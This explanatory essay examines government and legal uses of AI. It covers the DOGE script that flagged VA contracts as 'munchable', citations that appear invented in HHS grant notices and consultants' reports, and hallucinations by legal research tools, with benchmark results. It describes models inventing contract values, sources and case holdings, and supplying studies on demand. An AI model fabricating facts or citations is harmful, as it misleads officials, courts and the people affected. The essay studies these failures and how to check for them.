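According to *DOGE Days*, Lavingia's blog account of his time at VA, the script extracted text from the contract files, used a language model to flag candidates for cancellation, and put these in a spreadsheet for review. ProPublica identifies the models only as older, general-purpose ones from OpenAI. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because VA already had a contract for it.

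*DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, ProPublica reporting republished by the Orlando Advocate, quotes long passages of the prompts. The script made two requests to the model for each contract. The first asked for ten pieces of information, including the vendor, a description and the total value, with "Not found" for anything the model could not find. The second asked whether the contract was "munchable."

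Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. ProPublica puts this at about 2,500 words, but at six characters per word, including the space, it is closer to 1,700. According to a comment in the code, the cutoff was meant to stay within "token limits", which cap how much text a model can take in at once. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much.

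The verdict depended mainly on how far a service was from the patient. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was necessary consultants whose work VA could not bring in-house. The instructions told the model to keep both. A service was munchable if it was "multiple layers removed from veterans care" or if VA's own employees could easily take it over. The instructions also included long lists of services to keep or cancel.

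### Contracts worth $34 million each

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, for a total of about $37 billion. At least one was worth $35,000, so the model overstated its value nearly a thousandfold.

ProPublica found that the script sometimes gave the model an outdated version of the contract, so even an accurate reading could produce a wrong value. At other times the model hallucinated, reporting an irrelevant number from the page as the contract's value. Neither problem explains why so many values were identical. Unrelated errors would probably vary, so the model may have been copying a number from standard wording that many of the documents shared. Sorting the spreadsheet by value would have revealed the repetition within minutes.

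A model asked for information it was not given tends to invent it, because its training has often rewarded guessing over saying "I don't know". If a contract's value appeared after the first 10,000 characters, the model was still asked for it, and the text it received may have contained several other dollar amounts it could use instead. The "Not found" option should have helped, but other instructions worked against it. A general instruction before both requests told the model to "always provide comprehensive" descriptions of who supplied what to whom. It also explained which contracts to cancel, which was irrelevant to finding a contract number. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model.

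In one case the model did answer "Not found" for every field, which suggests that the script had extracted little readable text from the file. The second request still produced a verdict of munchable. The model's explanation began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and went on to assume that the contract was for administrative services. The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients and which the contract called "critical safety devices".

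The published prompts allowed "N/A" as a verdict for contract modifications, but had no verdict for text with too little information to judge. Missing information instead counted in favour of cancellation, although a few lines of code could have sent every contract with missing fields to a person.

### Undefined and conflicting criteria

Nearly every justification used some form of the phrase "direct patient care". The prompt gave examples, such as physical examinations and medication, but no rule for background services that doctors and nurses depend on. The model therefore flagged internet service for VA offices as several layers removed from clinical care. This was a reasonable reading of the criterion, even though modern hospitals can hardly work without the internet.

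The prompt also left "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultants" and "proven efficacy" undefined. For maintenance contracts, the model had to consider whether the price appeared reasonable, but it had no other prices for comparison.

Some of the instructions conflicted, so a contract to service ceiling lifts, for example, fit both the services to keep and those to cancel. The services to keep included maintenance of critical medical equipment, while those to cancel included "healthcare technology management", hospitals' usual term for maintaining medical equipment.

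A later addition to the script, under a heading about "past analysis errors", listed three more kinds of contract to flag, one with an exception for work tied directly to patient care. Lavingia told ProPublica that someone at DOGE had most likely complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found no corrections for contracts that the model had wrongly flagged. Revisions like these can catch more waste, but they remove no false alarms and will probably add new ones.

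The model sometimes failed to follow even clear instructions. The prompt exempted 17 kinds of audit, inspection and review, yet the model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services", including one it described as essential to accurate medical records and billing.

### Could VA's own staff do the work?

The model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could easily do the work. Whether they could depends on who works at VA, what they can do and whether they have time. The published prompts contain none of this information, and the opening pages of a contract are unlikely to include it.

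Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies governmental use of AI, told ProPublica that deciding whether to bring contracted work in-house requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and the available staff. He added that some of the listed services are cheaper to buy from outside firms. VA had a hiring freeze and a goal of cutting about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that outside firms might do some of this work better.

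Lavingia had some of the missing data. By his third day, he had extracted personnel records and built an organisation chart of VA covering almost half a million employees. Adding headcounts to the prompt might have ruled out some of the worst suggestions. But a headcount doesn't show whether a hospital's technicians have any free hours, so someone would still have to ask the hospital.

### What a stronger model would fix

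The script's errors had four main causes, and a better model removes only one of them outright:

| Cause | Example | Would a stronger model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old general-purpose model | Flagged audits that the prompt exempted | Mostly |
| Missing input | Saw only the first 10,000 characters | Only if someone also changed the code |
| Undefined criterion | Internet service judged too far from patient care | No, VA has to decide what counts |
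| Institutional knowledge | Assumed that staff could take over the work | Only with data or answers from VA |

A stronger model given the same truncated text might write "Not found" more often, but it would probably still guess sometimes, as even very accurate models do. It might also point out that two instructions conflict, which would help if someone read its comments before running it on thousands of contracts. VA did not need a language model to find contract values, because accurate figures are in public databases such as USASpending.

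### The defence that people made the decisions

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that staff later corrected the wrong values. He also said VA terminated no contracts without human review. VA's press secretary said decisions followed multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff.

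A crude first filter can be worth having if reviewers have time to properly check the contracts it flags. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking all 76,000 contracts that VA said it was reviewing would take 38,000 hours, while checking 2,000 flagged ones would take 1,000. A false alarm would then take up half an hour of a reviewer's time, and no veteran would lose a service.

The number of cancellations partly supports the defence. ProPublica confirmed that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. In September 2026, VA OIG reported that the department had terminated 435 contracts out of 2,210 contract actions it reviewed (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). Even if all 435 had been on the script's list, VA would have terminated fewer than a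 quarter of the flagged contracts, though it may have let others expire, which does not count as termination.

The script also can't have caused the first wave of cuts, because VA (2025) announced 585 cancellations in early March, about two weeks before Lavingia arrived. In February, DOGE staff had picked out more than 870 contracts, concentrating on categories such as "consulting" and "research", according to The Spokesman-Review. VA staff objected to many of them, but department leaders cut them anyway. The department began reversing some cancellations a day after celebrating the savings (ABC News, *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities*), so it was evidently able to make bad cancellations without AI.

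But human review could also be weak during those weeks. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a summary of VA OIG's report, says that officials received 1,049 contract actions on February 21 and had under 11 hours to review them, clear them with senior managers and report back. One person working without a break would have had about 38 seconds for each, though the work was spread over several offices. Some offices did not finish, and the director of one VA contracting office told VA OIG that VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to proceed regardless. Before the script, one internal email had limited staff to 255 characters to justify keeping a contract.

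These deadlines came before Lavingia's list, so they do not show how long reviewers had to check it. But the pressure continued, with VA's contracting office and senior advisers issuing at least 47 orders to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts from February through June. A reviewer in a hurry would have had little reason to open the ceiling-lift contract, because the model's explanation sounded plausible.

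Lavingia's argument that the 30-day deadline made a manual review impossible is also weaker than it sounds. According to *Veterans Affairs* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, VA had 2,658 contracting officials in November 2025, after cutting their number by about 15% since April. Lavingia put the number of contracts at 90,000, which is about 34 per official, or slightly more than one a day for 30 days. The officials had other work, and the contracts were surely not spread evenly, but many officials would already have known theirs. VA had also written a questionnaire asking whether each contract provided direct care or required skills that VA could not hire. These questions were close to the script's, but they were addressed to people who could find out the answers. According to Bureaucracy Times, the deadlines left no time to use the questionnaire properly.

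The claim that staff corrected the values is difficult to check, but VA's figures for Congress contained large errors. In May 2025, the department valued one contract action at more than $21 billion, when the correct figure was about $74 million. Bureaucracy Times attributes such errors to a dashboard that miscalculated values and to officials who did not know contracting terminology. These causes differ from the script's misreadings, but the errors suggest that a wildly wrong value could get past VA's checks.

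Lavingia's description of his script as a rough aid also fits poorly with his plans for it. In late March he put the code online for others to use and improve, and he told ProPublica it would have been "cool" if the entire federal government had used it. He also deployed a more finished version in VA's cloud. *DOGE Days* mentions no test of the script's verdicts against those of contracting specialists. OMB published its safeguards for high-impact AI only after the script's first runs.

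### What later investigations found

In a letter of June 13, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked VA OIG to investigate the cancellations (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025). Democratic committee staff had analysed more than 650 terminated contracts and concluded that most appeared to be for direct services to veterans or critical operations. The senators also asked which terminated contracts Lavingia had identified, what instructions he had received and who had approved his code.

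VA OIG's September 2026 report put the value of the terminated contracts at about $1.1 billion. VA had initially reported $120.9 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*. A list that VA sent to Congress in July 2025 showed 1,667 contracts as terminated or being terminated, but VA OIG found only 366, and VA later reinstated 17 of those. Most of the others, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps, had ended normally. VA OIG found that VA had generally complied with the rules for terminating contracts, according to Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*. VA OIG made no recommendations.

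Those totals do not show how many terminations began with a "munchable" label. To find out, an investigator could match the script's spreadsheet against federal contracting records, then ask the officials who signed each termination what they had read first. ProPublica's reporters found the two dozen by doing some of this matching by hand.

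## Invented sources in government documents

On August 19, 2026, a federal judge in Washington blocked new rules for a US grant program that aims to prevent teenage pregnancy. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had cited scientific articles in support of the rules, some of which appear not to exist. The fullest account of the case, *Hennepin County v. HHS*, is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). Reporters could read the code and prompts in the VA contract script, but nobody has published a prompt or chat log from HHS, so any conclusion that AI was used rests on the citations themselves.

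### Seven articles on "body literacy"

Congress has paid for the program since 2010 and set aside $101 million for 2026. By law, three-quarters of the grant money (Tier 1) goes to replicating programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest (Tier 2) goes to developing and testing new ones. On June 23, 2026, HHS published a funding notice for each tier. Both notices required abstinence education and "body literacy", by which HHS meant an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS cancelled most of the existing grants, 53 of 67 according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

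HHS cited seven articles on body literacy across the two notices. Two counties and two nonprofits sued on July 14, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, tried to find each article. The plaintiffs filed the results on July 15, 22 days after the notices came out. Two of the articles seemed to be entirely made up. Three more had not appeared in the journals HHS named, although their titles resembled those of articles the same authors had published in other journals. The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two.

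Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group whose lawyers worked on the plaintiffs' brief, argued in the brief that the real articles would not have supported HHS's claims either. HHS used one citation to support a claim about "adolescent sexual decision-making", but the nearest real article analyses rates of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners. It used another to support the claim that girls who receive body literacy education are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviews how well fertility-awareness methods of family planning work. The brief gives no such detail about the third.

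### What the court ordered

The legal ground was the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". To pass this test, the action must be reasonable and reasonably explained. Judge Christopher Cooper concluded that the new policy would probably fail for several reasons, most of them unrelated to footnotes. HHS had banned content that "normalizes" teenage sexual activity without defining the word. It had required abstinence education from everyone without addressing the evidence that abstinence-only teaching generally does not work. It had also cut Tier 1 grants from five years to two and stopped mentioning its own review of which programs are effective, without acknowledging the change.

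The citations take up only a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and HHS would probably have lost even if they had been perfect. But they were relevant to the body literacy requirement. HHS had written of a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and the court had seen no evidence of any existing pregnancy prevention program centred on body literacy. Even a genuine article linking body literacy to abstinence would not have satisfied Tier 1, because the law requires a program that has already been tested.

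The accompanying *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. The judge did not restore the grants HHS had already cancelled, because it was unclear whether that power belonged to this court or to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. HealthDay's headline, *Community Health Grants Spared for Now*, is therefore misleading about those grants.

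The dispute has since shifted to where the program's money goes. According to Georgetown Law's docket summary, the plaintiffs filed a motion in September to hold the program's funds. The summary lists no appeal by HHS as of September 16. In October, Hennepin County alleged that the administration had illegally awarded funds to a contractor with links to Trump, in unusual haste and out of public view (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

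### Did HHS use AI?

Nobody has established that HHS used AI to write the notices. Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" they were cited for, and called this pattern "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but the court made no finding about how HHS wrote the notices. The plaintiffs had gone only slightly further, arguing that it was "reasonable to infer" that AI was the likely cause.

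HHS could have given another explanation for the citations, but its *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) did not mention them when defending the policy on its merits. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) pointed this out. HHS's silence is not an admission, since its lawyers said they could not fully discuss the merits at such short notice, and they also left many of the plaintiffs' other points unanswered.

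The inference still seems fairly strong. Human error could easily explain one wrong journal name in seven references. It is a much weaker explanation for three titles that nearly match those of real articles, each listed with a real author and the wrong journal, alongside two articles that nobody can find. Deliberate forgery is possible, but a forger would gain little by garbling the details of real articles.

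An earlier case involving the same department produced direct evidence of AI use. In May 2025, the White House published the "MAHA Report" on children's health, from a commission led by the HHS secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. According to HealthDay, The Washington Post counted 522 scientific footnotes in the first version, at least 21 of them with dead links. The Post also found that some of the web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds, which indicates that someone had used an OpenAI tool to gather sources. No comparable evidence has emerged about the funding notices.

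Some coverage is more definite than the judge's opinion. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) states that a judge "found" that HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist, and that five of the seven "were not real". The opinion uses the word "appear", rests on an incomplete record, and quotes Talmor's finding that three of the five resemble real articles.

### Two Deloitte reports and a South African draft

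In other cases, the organisation responsible admitted using AI or accepted it as the likely explanation. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review cost A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Rudge found about 20 errors, including invented academic works and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The Australian Financial Review reported the problem in August.

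The department posted a corrected version in October. It disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page plan for staffing its health service, for which it had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million. In November, The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations, some of which credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the plan but had used it "selectively" to support a small number of citations. By then the Australian refund had been in the news for weeks, which gave the firm an obvious reason to recheck the references in its other recent reports.

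South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment in April 2026. Journalists at News24 found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references did not exist. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft about two weeks after publication and said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification.

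Outsiders found the errors in all of these documents. Talmor was looking for weaknesses in an opponent's case, and Rudge happened to know the literature well enough to recognise that a cited book could not exist. The errors in Newfoundland went unnoticed for six months, which may be more typical of long reports with no determined opponent. False references can remain indefinitely in a report that nobody examines, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

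### How a search for support produces invented sources

An official who has already decided that schools should teach body literacy might write that girls who learn it are more likely to remain abstinent, then ask a chatbot for studies to cite. The chatbot may find such studies online or cite them from its training data, if they exist. If none exist, it should say so, but models often guess instead.

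Language models can imitate references more easily than they can reproduce them exactly. A model trained on thousands of fertility papers can generate plausible authors, title words and journals for the field. But a correct reference needs one particular combination of these, which may appear only a few times in the training data. If a model gets the author, title, journal and year right 90% of the time each, and the errors are independent, the whole reference is right only 0.9^4 ≈ 66% of the time. Three of the HHS citations look like this kind of error, each with a real author, a nearly correct title and the wrong journal.

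Asking a model for sources that support a conclusion already reached makes it more likely to invent one and makes the writer less likely to notice. The question "What does research show about body literacy and abstinence?" leaves room for the answer that it shows very little. If an official instead writes "Give me three studies showing that body literacy increases abstinence," a model trained to be helpful will tend to supply three, whether or not they exist. The official then has little reason to open the articles, since their titles match what the official already believed.

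We don't know whether anyone at HHS worked this way. Crosscheck argues that the bad citations appear exactly where the law required evidence and none was available, which fits this account well. But the plaintiffs did not challenge two of the seven citations, so HHS evidently had some real literature on the subject to cite.

Newer chatbots can search the web, which should make wholly invented articles rarer because the model can link to a page that exists. But when no evidence supports a claim, a model asked for some may return a real study on a related topic, like the review of fertility-awareness methods. The claim would still be unsupported, and the problem would be harder to catch than a missing article because the reference itself would be accurate.

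### Three checks on a citation

A citation can fail in three ways, and each takes a separate check. The checks get more expensive from top to bottom:

| Check | What the checker does | Failure in the HHS notices | Can automatic lookup settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Searches for the title and author | Two articles that nobody could find | Usually |
| Is it correctly described? | Compares author, title, journal and year with the record | Three articles credited to the wrong journals | Usually |
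| Does it support the claim? | Reads the source beside the sentence that cites it | A study of adults, cited for a claim about adolescents | No |

For the first two, software can check every reference against an index such as Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. A person has to follow up on any missing record, because many real older books, government reports and conference papers are not in the index. The matching also has to be strict, because a program that accepts any similar title by the same author would pass the three garbled HHS references as real.

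Checking that a source exists also fails to catch invented content attributed to a real source. The false quotation in the Australian report was attributed to a real court case, so a search for the case would have succeeded. Someone had to search the judgment for the quoted words to find the error. Lawyers checking for invented case law have the same problem, because a real case can be cited for something the court never said.

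The third check takes judgement as well as time. A study may support only a weaker version of the claim, or the same claim about a different group of people. Another language model could compare each article with the sentence that cites it and flag likely mismatches, and it would probably detect that the infection study was about adults. But that model can also be wrong, so its flags are more useful for deciding what a person should read first than what to skip.

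Suppose looking up a reference takes a minute and reading it properly takes half an hour. HHS could then have looked up its seven articles in seven minutes and read them in three and a half hours, which is very little time for a $101 million program. The 141 references in Deloitte's Australian report would take a little over two hours to look up and about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks, to read. An organisation in a hurry will be tempted to automate the first two checks and skip the third. It can then replace every reference that fails with a real article on the same subject, and the list will pass the lookup even though nobody knows whether the articles support the claims.

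### Do the findings survive?

Deloitte said the corrections to the Australian report did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance was unchanged. Deloitte also stood by its recommendations in Newfoundland. The White House attributed the errors in the MAHA Report to "formatting issues" and said they did not negate the report's substance.

This defence can be right. A consultant may examine a computer system, read its documentation and interview the people who run it, then add academic references to the background chapter because clients expect them. A false book title in that chapter does not change what the consultant found in the system. A reader can test this by checking whether anything else supports the sentence that cites the false source. Sometimes a table of data or an interview does, and the sentence can stand.

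In places, Deloitte's corrected report replaced a single invented reference with five or more new ones, rather than with the one real source it had meant to cite. Rudge took this to suggest that the original claim had not been based on any particular evidence. A writer who had drawn the claim from a source could normally name it.

False references are evidence about how carefully an organisation reviewed the rest of a document. Suppose that 10% of reports get a careless review, and that invented references survive in half of those but in only 2% of the carefully reviewed ones. A report with an invented reference then has a 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.018) ≈ 74% chance of having had a careless review, up from 10%. These numbers are made up, but there is little doubt that an invented reference raises the probability that the review was careless. This matters most for the parts of a document that outsiders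 cannot check, such as confidential interviews. An invented reference does not show that any particular finding is false, and a client who has the underlying data can still check the findings directly.

Malatsi took a stricter view than Deloitte, saying the false references had compromised the credibility of the whole South African draft. That position is easier to take on a draft, which a government can withdraw with little disruption, than on a finished plan that a health service is already using.

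A US agency in court mostly cannot use the consultants' defence. Judges consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted, not justifications its lawyers supply later. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all programming had to address abstinence or body literacy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave this no weight, because HHS had written both requirements into the notices. By the same rule, HHS could not now justify these notices with better studies on body literacy. It would have to issue new notices and explain them properly.

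## AI legal research in law firms and courts

On April 3, 2026, a US federal appeals court removed a Kentucky lawyer, Steven Howe, from a client's appeal because of errors that an AI tool had put into his briefs. The authorities he cited were real, so checking that they existed, the kind of check that exposed the HHS citations, would not have caught the errors. Three quotations did not appear in the sources he named, and the briefs misdescribed two of the court's own decisions. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), Howe's brief claimed that one of these decisions had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's leading role in a crime, when it had upheld one.

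Howe had asked a staff member to upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool on the legal database Westlaw, to produce a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours. His office had bought the tool in August 2025, and he told the court he had never used it this way for an appeal brief. The judges first became suspicious because the file was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

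When a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, the lawyer supplies the law and can see whether the new version has changed it. A request for a whole brief still looks like drafting, but it also asks the tool to find the law. An awkward sentence takes a minute to rewrite, while a false account of a precedent can mislead a judge or lose the client's appeal.

Some lawyers used AI for legal research from the start. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge fined them $5,000. AI use at law firms is now routine. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a summer 2026 survey in which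 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That figure covers all tasks, not just legal research.

### The Stanford test of 2024

After *Mata*, legal database companies promoted AI tools with retrieval as the safe alternative to ChatGPT. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Casetext, which Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters later bought, said its tool did not make up facts. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study published in a law journal in 2025, tested such claims on three products.

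The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 concerned law that varies between places or had changed over time. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. They graded the answers by hand, and a separate grader agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

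An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
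| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column leaves out incomplete answers. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI on the overall rate only because it so often gave no usable answer. When it did answer, it was wrong more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. With 202 questions, the margin of error on a 17% rate is about five percentage points.

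LexisNexis replied that it had never promised perfection, only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free" (LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*). It meant that its links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues had already pointed out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard.

Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports that Thomson Reuters objected to the researchers' use of Ask Practical Law AI for researching cases and statutes, which was not its purpose. The tool draws only on practical guides by the company's own lawyers. But Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, which does search cases. It granted access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical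 Law AI.

The company's head of Westlaw products, Mike Dahn, responded that its own testing found about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question they rarely or never ask (Thomson Reuters). He may well be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. The two results can be consistent if the tool was good at routine questions and poor at unusual ones. But lawyers used the same tool for both, and only the company knew which kinds of question it had tested. Dahn conceded that such products could be more explicit about their specific limitations.

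### How retrieval fails in law

A tool with retrieval can fail at several points, most simply by fetching the wrong document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal concept with a similar name. Finding the right case often requires legal analysis before the search begins. One question described a fatal plane crash and asked whether a court should dismiss the lawsuit. The real issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI fetched material about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations.

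A tool can also fetch the right case and misstate its holding, the court's decision on the legal question. Judgments describe the losing side's arguments at length and often summarise lower-court rulings before reversing them, so a passage can state the opposite of what the court decided. Westlaw's tool stated that one court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's developer. Reasoning errors of this kind contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. The errors in Howe's briefs two years later look much the same.

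Overturned rulings are even harder to handle, because the text of an old decision doesn't change when a later court rejects it. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on car searches as good law and cited the case that had abolished it. In another answer, it applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It linked to a case that described the *Casey* standard but had not itself been overturned, so the database marked that case with a positive symbol. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases flagged as bad law, which would have removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

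A tool may also accept a false premise in the question. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge. But this failure was fairly rare. It contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations, and the tools often corrected false premises.

A simple lookup would miss most of these errors, so the position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether the cited authority supports the specific claim, in the right jurisdiction and at the right date.

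### Newer tests

The products in the Stanford test are now old. LexisNexis released a successor, Protégé, in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR* (2025), which compared three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 research questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products were 78% to 81% accurate when they gave an answer, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The AI products scored 74% to 78% on a combined measure of accuracy, citations and presentation, while the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, scored 69%.

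This is well above the best Stanford result of 65%, though the two tests are hard to compare. Stanford required a correct answer with valid citations, while Vals AI scored accuracy and citations separately. Vals AI also told each product which jurisdiction to search, which removed a common source of error. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and the market leaders were missing (Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). A firm therefore can't use the result to judge how accurate its Westlaw or Lexis subscription is. But the result does undermine the idea that lawyers' own research is nearly perfect and that AI falls short of it.

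*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tested what models do when the right precedent is missing. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the passage was citing. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. A model is in roughly the same position when its search returns only the wrong cases. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was 88.2% accurate when the right holding was always present, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how a model behaves when the right holding is absent. Demir used small or cheap models at their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger ones may abstain more.

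Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions where no option was right, and declined to answer 26% of the questions where one was. That may be a good trade for a lawyer, since an unnecessary refusal leads to another search, while a wrong holding can end up in a brief. The best text model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed.

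AI can also check citations after someone has written the brief. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, put errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, working in several steps with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of flags that were correct, was only 55.0%. This implies that about 41% of its flags were correct, so a lawyer would have spent most of the follow-up time on false alarms. All the models struggled with subtle errors. GPT-5 is no longer current, and a newer model would probably do better.

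These studies measure different tasks, and the review *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each as a snapshot of particular tools. Tools have clearly become better at answering ordinary research questions, but there is less evidence that they have become better at declining to answer when the right authority is missing.

### Counting the court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025 to find out whether they were a problem for courts. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied in a decision that someone relied on AI-invented material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. He also includes some decisions that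 discuss suspected AI use without confirming it.

Hicks notes that most of the matters in the database involve people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of lawyers' mistakes. The database includes invented cases and also real authorities cited for something they do not support, which appeared in 933 of the 2,203 matters listed when Demir consulted it.

The count cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. The database has 1,390 cases for 2026 so far, which would be a rate of 1.4% if AI helped with 100,000 filings over that time, or 0.014% if it helped with 10 million. The count is also incomplete, because it includes an error only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it in a decision that Charlotin can find. He says his coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. The Administrative Office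 of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, told the Senate that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally, so it can't supply the missing cases.

Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Better tools are a plausible cause, but part of the fall is probably due to delays in adding cases. The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May. If the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, it now lists about 175 more cases decided by that date. Adding a similar backlog could erase the drop from the second quarter to the third. Judges may also be less likely to notice errors now that false descriptions of real cases are replacing wholly invented ones.

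### How the errors got through

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, filed an emergency motion on April 9, 2026, in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. On April 18, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge in a letter and acknowledged that some of the errors were AI hallucinations.

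Dietderich said the firm had comprehensive policies and training on AI use (Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). The firm also admitted that its standard review had failed to detect the errors (Bar and Bench, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*). Few firms have more people to check a brief, so understaffing is an unlikely explanation. The emergency may have left little time for checking, but the other side's lawyers found the errors within nine days.

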